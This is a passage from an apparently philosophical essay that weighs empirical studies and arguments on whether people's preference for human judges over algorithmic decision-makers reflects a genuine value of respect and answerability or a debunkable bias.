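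These comments show that people outside philosophy also make the complaint about "people like me". But every decision in the study was automated and brought bad news, so the study cannot show that people would have felt more respected if a human had given them the same news. It also doesn't separate feeling respected from expecting an accurate decision or wanting a better result.

David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020) compared humans with algorithms in hiring and other personnel decisions. People thought an algorithm less fair, even where it might remove human bias, because they believed that it reduced a person to numbers and ignored his circumstances. This sounds like a complaint about respect, but people also inferred that the algorithm had used less accurate information than a human who reached the identical decision. Complaints about respect and accuracy are hard to separate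 here, since someone who ignores much of what matters about you slights you and is also likely to misjudge you.

Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, measured interactional justice, a person's sense that others have treated them with dignity and respect. They recruited 638 North Americans and kept the 446 who passed every attention check. In one story, participants imagined that they badly wanted a place on a training course at work, and that either their manager or an AI algorithm looked at their skills and attendance and decided whether to recommend them. Other stories concerned hiring, firing, promotion, bonuses and work assignments. The manager and the algorithm always had the same kinds of data, including one subjective item such as the employee's contribution to the team.

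People generally felt more respected when a human made the decision. They also felt more respected when the decision went their way, whether a human or an algorithm made it. On some measures, people preferred being approved by an algorithm to being turned down by a manager. So some of what people report as respect must be pleasure at the result.

Bankins and colleagues could exclude the effect of that pleasure by comparing a manager's refusal with an algorithm's, but they could not exclude the effect of beliefs about accuracy. An employee may suppose that a manager who works with her every day is a better judge of her contribution to the team, and the stories gave her no reason to think otherwise.

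*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach for patients. In its stories, a doctor or an AI either diagnosed an illness, such as skin cancer, or allocated a scarce resource, such as a ventilator. Participants thought the AI dehumanising in both settings, whether or not the decision went their way. For diagnoses, how respectfully they felt treated depended more on who decided than on what was decided, but the reverse was true for scarce resources.

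This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from Tasioulas's view. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a person or a machine diagnoses a cancer, but that someone who refuses a patient a ventilator has made a choice she should answer for. Perhaps people see a diagnosis as part of a conversation with their doctor, and miss that conversation when a machine diagnoses them. Or perhaps a patient who may die without a ventilator has little attention to spare for how the hospital treats him. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and participants may also have assumed that a doctor diagnoses more accurately.

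How fair people think an AI system is depends a good deal on whether its decision favours them, even when they have no human to compare it with. In an experiment with 929 participants, the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer and her colleagues varied whether an AI system allocated resources in the participant's favour and how much it disclosed about how it worked. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the system was fair.

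Nearly all of these participants imagined a decision about themselves or read about one concerning someone else. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* instead surveyed people about algorithmic evaluation in their own jobs. Perceived algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through employees' feeling that the organisation dehumanised them, rather than through their workload. This is a correlation, so unhappy employees may simply have a lower opinion of everything their employer does. The study also did not compare algorithmic evaluation with evaluation by a human manager, who can make people feel dehumanised too.

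### The same words under a different name

A cleaner method is to show everyone the same text and vary only what they believe about its author. If people who think a human wrote it feel more respected, the text cannot be the reason. This is close to the example of the two courthouses that issue identical orders.

In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) attributed the same legal decision to a human judge, an AI judge, or both together in an experiment with 264 participants. People rated the decision as less fair, both in its procedure and in how it treated the person concerned, when they believed it came from an AI judge. A decision attributed to a human and an AI together was rated about as fair as one attributed to a human. Because the decision was the same, neither its quality nor its leniency can explain the difference. But people's *beliefs* about its quality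 can still vary, since a reader who thinks AI judges often make mistakes may suspect one in a sound decision.

An experiment on medical advice suggests that people may feel more respected when a human judges them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports ratings from about 1,050 people, who read advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI, or both. They rated the advice as more empathic when the label named only a human. The effect was small, with average ratings differing by 0.27 standard deviations. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who saw the human label would give the higher empathy rating about 58 times in 100.

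The same readers also thought the human's advice was more reliable, with an effect size of 0.28. So the label lowered their opinion of the AI's competence almost exactly as much as their opinion of its empathy. It did not change how comprehensible they found the advice, so they were not just rating the AI lower on everything. These figures don't show whether the AI seemed less reliable because it seemed cold, or the other way round.

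Medical advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the AI's alone. In the court experiments, by contrast, adding a human removed most or all of the gap. One possible reason is that the judge in those experiments had the final say, while the label on the medical advice left it unclear who was in charge.

Accuracy matters less when someone wants sympathy rather than advice. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people received replies from a human or an AI, sometimes falsely labelled, and reported how heard they felt. They generally found the AI's replies more supportive. But they felt more heard and understood when they believed a human had replied, and this offset the AI's advantage, so that when the labels were true, they felt equally heard by both.

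*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. People found the replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human, though less so the more they suspected the human had used AI to edit them. The finding in the paper's title resembles the preference Dhami reported among offenders, in that people choose the human even though they believe the machine's work is better.

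These experiments are the best evidence that people value a human's attention apart from what the human produces. Beliefs about who is more accurate should largely not affect the results, because a sympathetic reply can't turn out to be wrong the way a forecast or verdict can. But nobody in the experiments made a decision about the recipient. People may want something quite different from a judge than from a friend who listens, and the burglary defendant could feel heard by a judge who then jails him for no good reason. The feeling measured also doesn't require a real human, since people felt heard when a reply was falsely labelled as coming from one.

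### When people know the error rate

One way to control for beliefs about accuracy is to tell people how accurate the decision-maker is, and to vary the figure. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this with 1,919 American job seekers in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system they would rather face from each pair. The systems wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The systems also differed in whether they explained their decisions, let applicants ask for a human from the start, offered human review after a rejection, and had an independent audit for bias. The researchers randomised all these features independently.

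The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that an applicant would choose a system.

| Feature of the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30 | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of the AI alone | 27.2 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| A human evaluation on request from the start | 12.9 |
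| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

A human decision-maker thus influenced people's choices about as much as a large cut in errors did. (The figures are averages over many choices, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as an exchange rate between one feature and another.)

Applicants did not want a human decision-maker more when the AI made more mistakes, which suggests that they did not want one only to catch those mistakes. Their preference for a human was 28.5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 when it rejected 20 per cent, and 23.9 when it rejected 30 per cent. They also did not value human review after a rejection more when the error rate was higher, although the most obvious use of review is to reverse mistakes. They slightly preferred a human who received suggestions from the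 AI to one who saw only the applicants it had passed. This preference did not grow with the error rate either, even though only the first human could accept someone the AI would have rejected.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the view that people want human judges for their accuracy, but it does not establish that people want respect. Wang and colleagues point out that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern, and did not ask applicants which of these they had in mind. Some applicants may have disbelieved the stated error rates or assumed that appeals would also be useless in a system that made many errors.

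Hope for leniency could also explain the experiment's result. The researchers stated only how often a system rejects qualified people, not how often it accepts unqualified ones, so an applicant with a thin CV may hope to charm a human. To rule this out, they would have had to state both rates.

The choices were hypothetical, and every system on offer used AI at some stage, so nobody could choose a purely human process. A job seeker who dislikes one employer's system can also apply elsewhere, unlike the burglary defendant.

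### People who prefer the machine

The preference for humans is far from universal. *Ruled by robots (2024)* reports an online experiment on redistribution in which over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human as the decision-maker. The researchers had thought that people might choose the algorithm for its impartiality, but worries about bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of a fair division.

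People may choose the machine but rate the human's decisions higher, or choose the human but rate the machine's replies higher, as they did in the research on empathy. So neither a choice nor a rating alone reliably shows what someone values. In the redistribution case, respect may not have mattered much, because dividing money by a rule involves little judgment of the person who receives it.

In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, college students thought AI graders were fairer than teachers. They believed the AI was more transparent, although experts often criticise AI systems as opaque. A student who has never learned why one teacher gives higher marks than another may find any fixed procedure an improvement. This result is about fairness and information, so it does not show whether the students felt more respected.

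People who expect prejudice have a more specific reason to avoid a human judge. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Florian Pethig and Julia Kroenung (2023) let unemployed women choose whether a human or an algorithm would evaluate their job prospects. The women were more likely to choose the algorithm when the human was a man than when the human was a woman, and further work suggested they did so because they thought the algorithm more objective than a man. Similarly, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2021) found that drawing attention to racial and economic inequality in medicine made people in the United States and Singapore more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first.

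Some groups with reason to fear prejudice may not react this way. In the 2026 follow-up to the robot court experiments, a human reviewer restored perceived fairness completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. If Black liberals had mainly distrusted the judge, we would expect them to have minded an algorithm's involvement less. Their remaining doubts seem to concern the algorithm, which may have learned from the decisions of prejudiced people.

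Choosing the algorithm also doesn't show that someone is indifferent to respect. A woman who expects a male interviewer to look down on her may choose the algorithm because she thinks it will assess her more accurately. She may also choose it because she doesn't want to be assessed by a man who holds her in contempt, even if he would give her the same score. Pethig and Kroenung's evidence about objectivity fits both motives, since contempt and inaccuracy usually come from the same prejudice. To separate the motives, an experiment would have to offer her a prejudiced man whose scores she knows to be as accurate as the algorithm's.

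## Is the preference for a human judge a bias?

When people want a human judge for reasons other than accuracy, their preference may not show that being judged by a human has a special value. Someone who drives across a continent because he is afraid of flying also wants something other than safety, but we don't conclude that driving has a special value.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein come close to this view in "Dignity", a chapter of *Noise*. As Tasioulas summarises it, the chapter describes two wishes. Defendants want to meet, face to face, a person who can consider their circumstances and perhaps depart from the rules out of mercy. Judges want to keep their discretion, and may feel like cogs in a machine without it. The three writers resist treating either wish as an objection of principle. They accept, however, that both wishes make people resist algorithms, so they mostly recommend using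 algorithms to aid human judgment. In their view, the goal of judgment is accuracy, not self-expression. Sunstein has elsewhere compared most fear of algorithms to a fear of spiders or cockroaches, though he thinks fear of algorithms is sometimes justified.

*Noise* does not dismiss the defendant's wish altogether. In a passage Heller quotes, it says that attempts to reduce noise raise serious concerns if they make it difficult or impossible for people to get a fair hearing.

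We should be more suspicious of a judge's preference for human judges than of a defendant's. In *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, an interview in Issues in Science and Technology, Kahneman says that judges find even the suggestion of uniformity threatening. A judge who stands to lose power has an obvious motive to think her discretion is valuable, and the defendant does not share that motive.

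Tasioulas thinks the chapter also misunderstands what the defendant wants. Departing from a rule is not noise if there are good reasons to depart from it and judges reliably follow those reasons. And the defendant may want a person to apply the rule even when his case clearly falls under it, so his concern need not be about discretion.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief or preference is no evidence for its object because of what causes it. *Noise* does not set one out step by step, but one in its spirit would be:

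1. People prefer human judges because of psychological causes, such as discomfort with unfamiliar technology, impatience with machines that make mistakes, and an emotional sense that a person should decide grave matters.
2. These causes would produce the preference even if being judged by a human had no value in itself.
3. If the causes of a preference would have produced it whether or not its object was valuable, the preference is no evidence that its object is valuable.
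4. So the preference for human judges is no evidence that being judged by a human is valuable in itself.
5. Nothing else gives us good reason to believe in this value.
6. So we have no good reason to believe in it.

If the preference for a human judge is a bias, it is not evidence that being judged by a fellow rational agent is valuable, though it might still be valuable.

Tasioulas would reply that he doesn't rely only on the offenders' preference, since he also appeals to respect for rational autonomy and to the litigant who loses. But these arguments depend at some point on how we judge particular cases, and a debunker will say that whatever causes the preference also distorts those judgments. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the causes are and whether they have anything to do with value.

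### Algorithm aversion

Much of the evidence about what causes the preference for a human judge comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster or decision-maker to an algorithm that does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a human, both, or neither, then chose whether to tie their reward to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

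These participants made an error by their own standards, because they wanted the reward and chose the forecaster likely to earn them less of it. But nobody in the studies was being judged. Someone who bets on the wrong forecaster gets nothing in return for the money he loses, whereas the burglary defendant says he gets something from a less accurate judge.

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) review the proposed causes of this aversion, which include people's reluctance to forgive algorithms, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, experts' belief in their own special skills, and a moral or emotional reaction to being judged by an algorithm. They say that preferring humans appears to be a serious mistake when algorithms are better at achieving an identifiable goal, such as predicting who will flee. They allow that there might be good reason to prefer the human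 in a particular case, and that algorithms may have advantages and drawbacks other than accuracy. Yet their remedy for moral qualms is to show people data on how well the algorithms perform. This should help someone who doubts the algorithm's accuracy, but it doesn't address the objection of a defendant who already accepts that the algorithm is more accurate.

They also warn of what other researchers call a "tragedy of algorithm aversion". People may be most averse to algorithms when the stakes are highest, as in decisions about jail or treatment for the critically ill, and so lose the most from their aversion. However, anyone who values an answerable judge would expect the same pattern, because it matters more that someone can answer for sending you to jail than for sending you a parking ticket.

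Sunstein and Gaffe are more sympathetic to people who want to make their own choices. A retiree may pick his own investments even though he realises that a computerised adviser would probably earn him more. They say he fulfils a desire for sovereignty over his own life, which gives him some welfare whatever his returns. Like the example of choosing a life partner, this one has limited relevance to a defendant, who does not decide his own case. But it suggests that accepting a worse result because one values how the decision is made isn't automatically a mistake.

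Other findings suggest that algorithm aversion is less general than its name implies. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. In their preliminary work *Do people like algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm then shifted preferences strongly towards it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant to use algorithms by default.

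The reluctance seems harder to remove when the decision is moral. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. People objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcomes were good, apparently because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. The aversion was difficult to eliminate, though limiting the machine to giving advice, or making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise. Research described by Chicago Booth Review found that people dislike algorithms in moral situations because they think algorithms consider only outcomes, whereas they expect a human to weigh values such as fairness and judge the specific case.

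These objections sound like Tasioulas's own, since he too thinks that the machine lacks the kind of mind a judge needs. A debunker can reply that a machine which seems unable to think will also seem likely to make mistakes, so the objection may still be about accuracy. But Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, point to evidence that people may reject algorithmic decisions without doubting their quality, and suggest that they want the decision-maker to have discretion. Even that preference is ambiguous, because discretion lets a judge respond to reasons but also lets a defendant avoid jail by being charming.

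### What Tasioulas's reply assumes

Tasioulas admits that the offenders who want a "human touch" can sound sentimental, but he thinks we should take the feeling seriously as "the intimation of a genuine intrinsic value". He interprets it as a feeling of being respected as a rational agent.

Tasioulas treats this feeling rather like an experienced doctor's hunch that a patient is ill, which may be right before she can say why. But we trust the doctor's hunches because later tests have confirmed many of them, and no test can independently confirm that something is valuable. Tasioulas therefore has to assume that our feelings about cases count as evidence in ethics unless we have some reason to distrust them. This assumption is common in moral philosophy and would be hard to do without. But it still allows a debunker to argue that the preference for a human judge is a bias, which would be a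 reason to distrust it.

Tasioulas also has to assume that no other explanation of the feeling is better than his, but three others are plausible. The defendant may hope to sway a human, doubt that the machine is accurate, or just find it strange to be judged by a machine. He could have all three reasons and also be responding to a real value, but the explanations predict different things.

| Why people prefer a human judge | If they know that judge and machine are equally accurate | If they know that the judge will be no more lenient | Once machine judges are familiar |
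|---|---|---|---|
| They hope to sway the judge | The preference remains if her errors are more often in their favour | It disappears | It remains, unless people learn to sway machines too |
| They doubt the machine's accuracy | It disappears | It remains | It fades if machines do well, but may grow if people see them make mistakes |
| They find machine judges strange | It remains | It remains | It fades |
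| They respond to a real value | It remains | It remains | It remains, unless people stop noticing what they lack |

A human judge can be more lenient than an equally accurate machine. If the judge wrongly releases ten defendants in a hundred and the machine wrongly jails ten in a hundred, they make the same number of errors. A defendant who cares only about his freedom will choose the judge, but a burglary victim has no reason to share that preference.

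The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues tests the prediction about accuracy most directly, and it suggests that doubts about accuracy do not fully explain the preference for a human judge. Hope of swaying the judge does not fully explain it either, because readers of the robot court stories thought the human fairer although they had nothing to gain. That hope may explain much more of what Dhami's offenders want. To exclude both explanations at once, an experiment would have to tell participants that the human and the machine make the same mistakes of both kinds, and none of these experiments did.

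The prediction about familiarity is largely untested. Sunstein and Reisch's participants changed their minds after reading a little about an algorithm's data, but reading about a system is very different from living under it. A proper test would need a place where machines had judged people for years.

Even that test might not settle the matter. The preference could survive simply because people are fond of their own species, or fade because they have got used to doing without something valuable. People who live beside a motorway often stop noticing the traffic but still sleep worse because of it.

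### If courts had always been automated

Since we can't wait for that test, we might try to imagine its result. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a method for detecting status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups were offered six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with more reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

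Bostrom and Ord's test applies to proposals to change some quantity, such as human intelligence. Someone who thinks that raising it would have bad consequences must also consider lowering it. If they think that would be bad too, they must explain why the present amount is best. The explanation might be that change is costly, as it would be if the United States adopted the metric system. Someone who can't give an explanation has reason to suspect that they are biased, because most quantities could take a wide range of values and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were already the best.

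We learn little about courts from the simple test, because humans already decide practically all bail cases. Someone who wants to keep it that way may just think that the more cases humans decide, the better, without believing that the current mix of judges and machines is ideal.

We therefore have to imagine the reverse case, a country where machines have decided bail for two hundred years and get 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A reformer proposes to replace them with human judges, who would get 150 wrong. Should the country accept 50 more mistakes for every 1,000 cases, some of which would put harmless people in jail, so that every defendant has a judge who can answer to him?

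Many people who want to keep human judges at home would probably hesitate to introduce them in the imaginary country if that meant more errors. If so, familiarity is affecting their judgment in at least one of the two cases, but the test doesn't show which. Its citizens are used to their machines, and may be clinging to a lower error rate just as we cling to our judges. The Californian survey has the same limitation. It suggests that customers favoured the service they already had, but doesn't show which service was better value.

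Hesitation doesn't show that the value is unreal, either. Someone might put up with 50 extra mistakes to keep the human judges he has at home, yet accept five but not 50 to introduce human judges somewhere else. His bias would then exaggerate a preference he would have anyway.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a Double Reversal Test. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that cancels its effect. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than ever. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord infer that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

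We can imagine a similar case involving bail decisions. A crime wave overloads the judges, who start to make more mistakes, so the city introduces a machine that brings the error rate back to its old level. When the crime wave ends, the machine makes fewer mistakes than the judges ever did. Anyone who would now keep the machine, but would have opposed it before the crime wave, needs to explain the difference.

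Bringing back the judges, however, would not be absurd in the way that poisoning the water would be. The treatment in Bostrom and Ord's example changes only how intelligent people are. The machine changes who decides as well as how many mistakes there are, and losing human judges might be a loss that the city accepted only because of the emergency. Bostrom and Ord say that their tests concern consequences and cannot fully address constraints on how we may treat people. If the city owes each defendant an answerable judge, it still owes him one after everybody has got used to the machine.

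### The experience machine

Philosophers have had a very similar dispute about Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved, while in reality you were only connected to the machine. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent refused in one study and 71 per cent preferred reality in another. Many philosophers concluded that contact with reality is good for us in itself, so pleasure is not all that matters in a life.

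Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. People who value reality above all should say yes. In one version, where life outside would be worse, only three of 24 participants did. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that biases such as attachment to the status quo may explain why people refuse to plug in.

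This result is less damaging than it looks. People who decline a worse life are not just showing a preference for the familiar, and someone can value reality without valuing it above everything else. Critics also complained that the samples were small, and that people who unplugged would lose their relationships. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports a comparison that asked whether a stranger named Boris should connect to the machine. About 48 per cent said yes in the ordinary version, and just over 60 per cent said yes in a version designed to leave Boris no status quo to preserve. Removing the status quo therefore made some difference, but almost 40 per cent still did not choose the machine. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only our experiences matter to our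 well-being.

People asked to imagine the experience machine often change the scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused to plug in during Weijers's study had ignored one of the scenario's stipulations, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Among people who chose reality in another study, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of non-philosophers failed to imagine the scenario properly. Readers who imagine two courthouses that reach identical decisions may likewise still believe that the algorithm will make more mistakes. They would then prefer the human judge because they expect better results, and asking experts instead would not obviously help.

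Attachment to the status quo can be a response to something valuable. Weijers (2019) tested different versions of the scenario to find out what people were attached to, and found that it was mainly the people they loved. Someone who will not leave his family for a stranger's promise of bliss prefers the status quo, but it would be odd to call his preference a bias. Similarly, a defendant may be attached to human judges because he is used to having someone to whom he can explain himself. The fact that he is used to this doesn't tell us whether it is worth having.

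### Causes and feelings

Every preference has some cause, so finding the cause of one does not show that it is mistaken. Evolution probably explains why we are afraid of heights, and heights are dangerous. The explanation would discredit the fear only if we would be just as afraid if heights were harmless. Likewise, explaining why people prefer human judges would discredit the preference only if it would be just as strong when it didn't matter whether anyone could answer for a decision, and the research on algorithm aversion does not show that it would be.

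Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that people's moral qualms about algorithms may be a heuristic, or rule of thumb. Whether this heuristic misleads people depends on what it is a guide to. As a guide to accurate decisions, it misleads them whenever the machine is more accurate, but it may work well as a guide to decision-makers who can answer for what they do.

Debunkers also depend on moral feelings. Most of us are horrified when a court mistakenly jails a harmless man, and psychology can presumably explain our horror. If having a psychological cause made a feeling worthless as evidence, we would lose much of our reason to care about accurate courts. No experiment could establish that accuracy is the goal of judgment, because that is a claim about what judgment ought to achieve.

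The strength of a feeling also doesn't show that it is a response to a value. In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. Many of the others felt strongly about it, and they were wrong. Strong feelings can also persist after people learn that they are groundless, as when someone knows that a spider is harmless and still cannot touch it. If the wish for a human judge were a phobia of this kind, it too would persist after proof that the machine was accurate. So although applicants in the hiring experiment still wanted a human whatever the error rate, this is not enough to show that their preference was justified.

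A defendant may still want a human judge after thinking carefully about it, whereas a person with a phobia usually wishes he could get rid of it. This is some evidence that the preference is not a bias, but it is weak, since people often have a moral reaction first and find reasons for it afterwards, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001.

The preference for a human judge would be better evidence that human judges are valuable if it depended on the feature that is supposed to make them so. If people want an answerable judge, they should strongly prefer one who has studied the case and can explain her decision to one who signs whatever the algorithm recommends. But in the 2026 follow-up to the robot court experiments, participants were generally satisfied even with a human who barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, as long as she had the final say. This looks more like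 a response to a person's presence than to answerability, although they may have assumed that whoever has the final say will also answer for the decision.

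## Do real judges, or humans who approve a machine's output, provide it?

So far, the judge in the burglary case has listened, weighed the daughter's needs against the seriousness of the charge, and stood by her order. Real judges often do less. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in a 1929 article that in hard cases he waited for a hunch and then looked for a legal justification. Megan Stevenson, an American legal scholar, reported in 2018 that bail hearings in Philadelphia usually lasted a minute or two. In 2013, a judge in Miami set bail of $5,000 for a teenager on a drug charge. She laughed and said "adios" as she left, so he called her back and doubled the bail.

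Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he has compared real machines with ideal judges. He accepts that a judge's mind may be close to a black box and that her stated reasons may be little better than rationalisations. He cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. He says that how far judges fall short is a matter for investigation.

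Hutcheson's hunches need not trouble him much. If a judge gives up a hunch whenever she cannot find a sound legal argument for it, the law still helps determine what she decides. The problem is a judge who could have justified either decision and writes up whichever she feels like. Haste is more serious, because a magistrate who gives a defendant ninety seconds cannot have weighed much, even though he signs the order and could in principle be asked about it. The Miami judge was fully answerable, since the whole courtroom saw what he did and why, but he still humiliated someone, which a machine would not have done.

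Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, notes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that where governments put pressure on the courts, even a well-meaning judge's reasons may not reflect everything that led to her decision. AI might then look better by comparison. But Stern also points out that governments and companies can influence how a system is designed and trained. A government that can bully its judges can probably also choose its software, which can't resign in protest as a judge can.

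Harry Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, answers the objection by setting a lower standard for judges. He considers whether English courts should enforce an AI system's ruling on a construction dispute if the parties had agreed to accept it. He thinks they should not, because a binding decision needs a human author who can take responsibility for it and a process that courts can supervise. Wisdom and empathy are welcome but not required. Stated reasons are not required either, since English law lets the parties agree that an arbitrator need not give any. Most real judges meet this standard. The judge in Miami meets it too, though that did little to help the teenager.

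The objection therefore succeeds in part. It shows that real courts give people less of the value of having an answerable judge than the burglary judge example suggests, but not that having such a judge is worthless. A city deciding whether to replace its judges should ask what those judges actually give defendants.

### Juries give no reasons

Many countries let juries decide the gravest criminal charges, even though jurors do not explain their verdict and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. The public accepts juries although, in Stern's view, they lack explainability, reciprocity and the accountability that comes with reasons. She infers that explanation may not be what people miss in automated decisions. The problem may instead be "the total absence of the human and moral framework" that we associate with justice.

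Tasioulas thinks the jury widens reciprocity, whereas Stern thinks it has none. They seem to mean different things by the word. Stern means an exchange of reasons between the court and the litigant. Tasioulas means that those who judge and those who are judged recognise and exercise the same rational capacity under the same law. Twelve citizens who argue about whether the accused broke the law exercise that capacity, even if they never tell him what they said. So a jury can have reciprocity in Tasioulas's sense without having it in Stern's.

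This doesn't solve Tasioulas's problem, because he also values answerability, and jurors have very little of it. In England a juror who reveals the jury's deliberations commits a crime, so the accused cannot make her answer for her reasons. She is much like the anonymous official who decides on proper legal grounds and whom nobody may question. If a jury trial fully respects the accused, respecting him does not require a decision-maker who answers to him.

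Tasioulas could reply that jurors answer to one another, since a juror who wants to convict has to persuade the others, and that the judge answers for the directions and the sentence. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand why he was convicted, for instance from the judge's directions or from precise questions the jury answered. The public may also accept juries mainly because they protect people from the state, which would be a reason based on results.

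Still, it is hard to believe that every jury trial disrespects the accused. More plausibly, explanation, answerability and reciprocity are separate goods, and a procedure can make up for having little of one by having more of another. If so, a computer system that gave perfect explanations of its decisions would still lack answerability and reciprocity. But Tasioulas could no longer treat the lack of an answerable judge as decisive evidence that someone has not been respected.

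### The value of a mere possibility

Tasioulas has another reply to the complaint about ideal judges. However badly judges behave, he says, human adjudication has value because explainability, answerability and reciprocity remain *possible* in it. People can therefore place a valuable kind of hope in human adjudication that would be misplaced in an AI system.

By this reasoning, Plato's slave doctor also gives his patients something valuable, since he is human and could explain the treatment. But a patient who gets no explanation is not much consoled to learn that his doctor could have given one. Hope can even make things worse. A boy whose father lives across town and never visits can hope that he will come on Sunday, but it is far from obvious that this makes him better off than a boy whose father is dead.

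A possibility is sometimes valuable as a chance, as a lottery ticket is before the draw. If one judge in five really listens, each defendant has a one-in-five chance of a hearing worth having. But the value of that chance depends on how often judges listen, which is what the critic was asking about.

The possibility also makes some complaints appropriate. Because the judge could have looked up while the defendant was explaining about his daughter, he can blame the judge for not doing so, and a higher court can tell the judge to do better. Meliniotis has something like this in mind when he says that a human adjudicator may fail to live up to the ideals of judgment, whereas an AI system cannot stand in any relation to them. This difference is real, but most people would rather be respected than be entitled to complain of disrespect.

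The hope makes more sense for the court as a whole than for a particular hearing. A city with hasty judges can appoint more judges and lengthen the hearings. If it dismisses them all, it may soon have nobody who knows how to do the job. Tasioulas has therefore given the city a reason to keep its judges and reform them. But future defendants would benefit, while the man who gets a ninety-second hearing today would be worse off if a machine would have sent him home.

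### People with reason to distrust their courts

Susienka concedes that people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment, in a country that has long applied its laws unequally, might prefer an AI judge, and she does not think we should necessarily stop them. But she is wary of building policy on such preferences. A 2021 poll found that over half of Europeans would support replacing some legislators with AI, and she thinks this should make us ask how people came to trust one another so little. She would rather we work on that distrust than hand the most vulnerable parts of our lives to machines.

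This may be good advice for a government, but it is hard on the defendant. If the local judges have treated his family with contempt for generations, he cannot wait for them to improve. Forcing him to appear before them, so that society does not give up on human judgment, would make him endure their contempt for the sake of other people's moral education. The concession that he may choose the machine is therefore right. It implies that judgment by a human is owed to him but that he can waive it, as a patient can waive the right to a second opinion.

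Susienka also argues that people degrade themselves by handing over hard decisions. This argument does not depend on what the defendant wants, but she lets his wishes override it by allowing him to choose.

His choice does not show that the machine would treat him better. Susienka observes that COMPAS wrongly rated black people as likely reoffenders more often than white people, and more often wrongly rated white people as unlikely to reoffend. A black defendant who chose such a system might escape a judge's contempt and still go to jail because of what past judges and police officers had done. To choose sensibly, he would need to know how often the system makes mistakes about people like him.

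### What a signature adds

Cities are more likely to keep a judge who signs what a machine has written than to abolish judges. Stern describes Phoenix, a platform in some Chinese courts that analyses a case and drafts a judgment for the judge to review and sign. According to an April 2025 report, courts had used it in over 15,000 cases and increased their efficiency by nearly 40 per cent. The American Arbitration Association offers something similar for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Meliniotis explains that an AI system summarises the claims and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate. The system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues.

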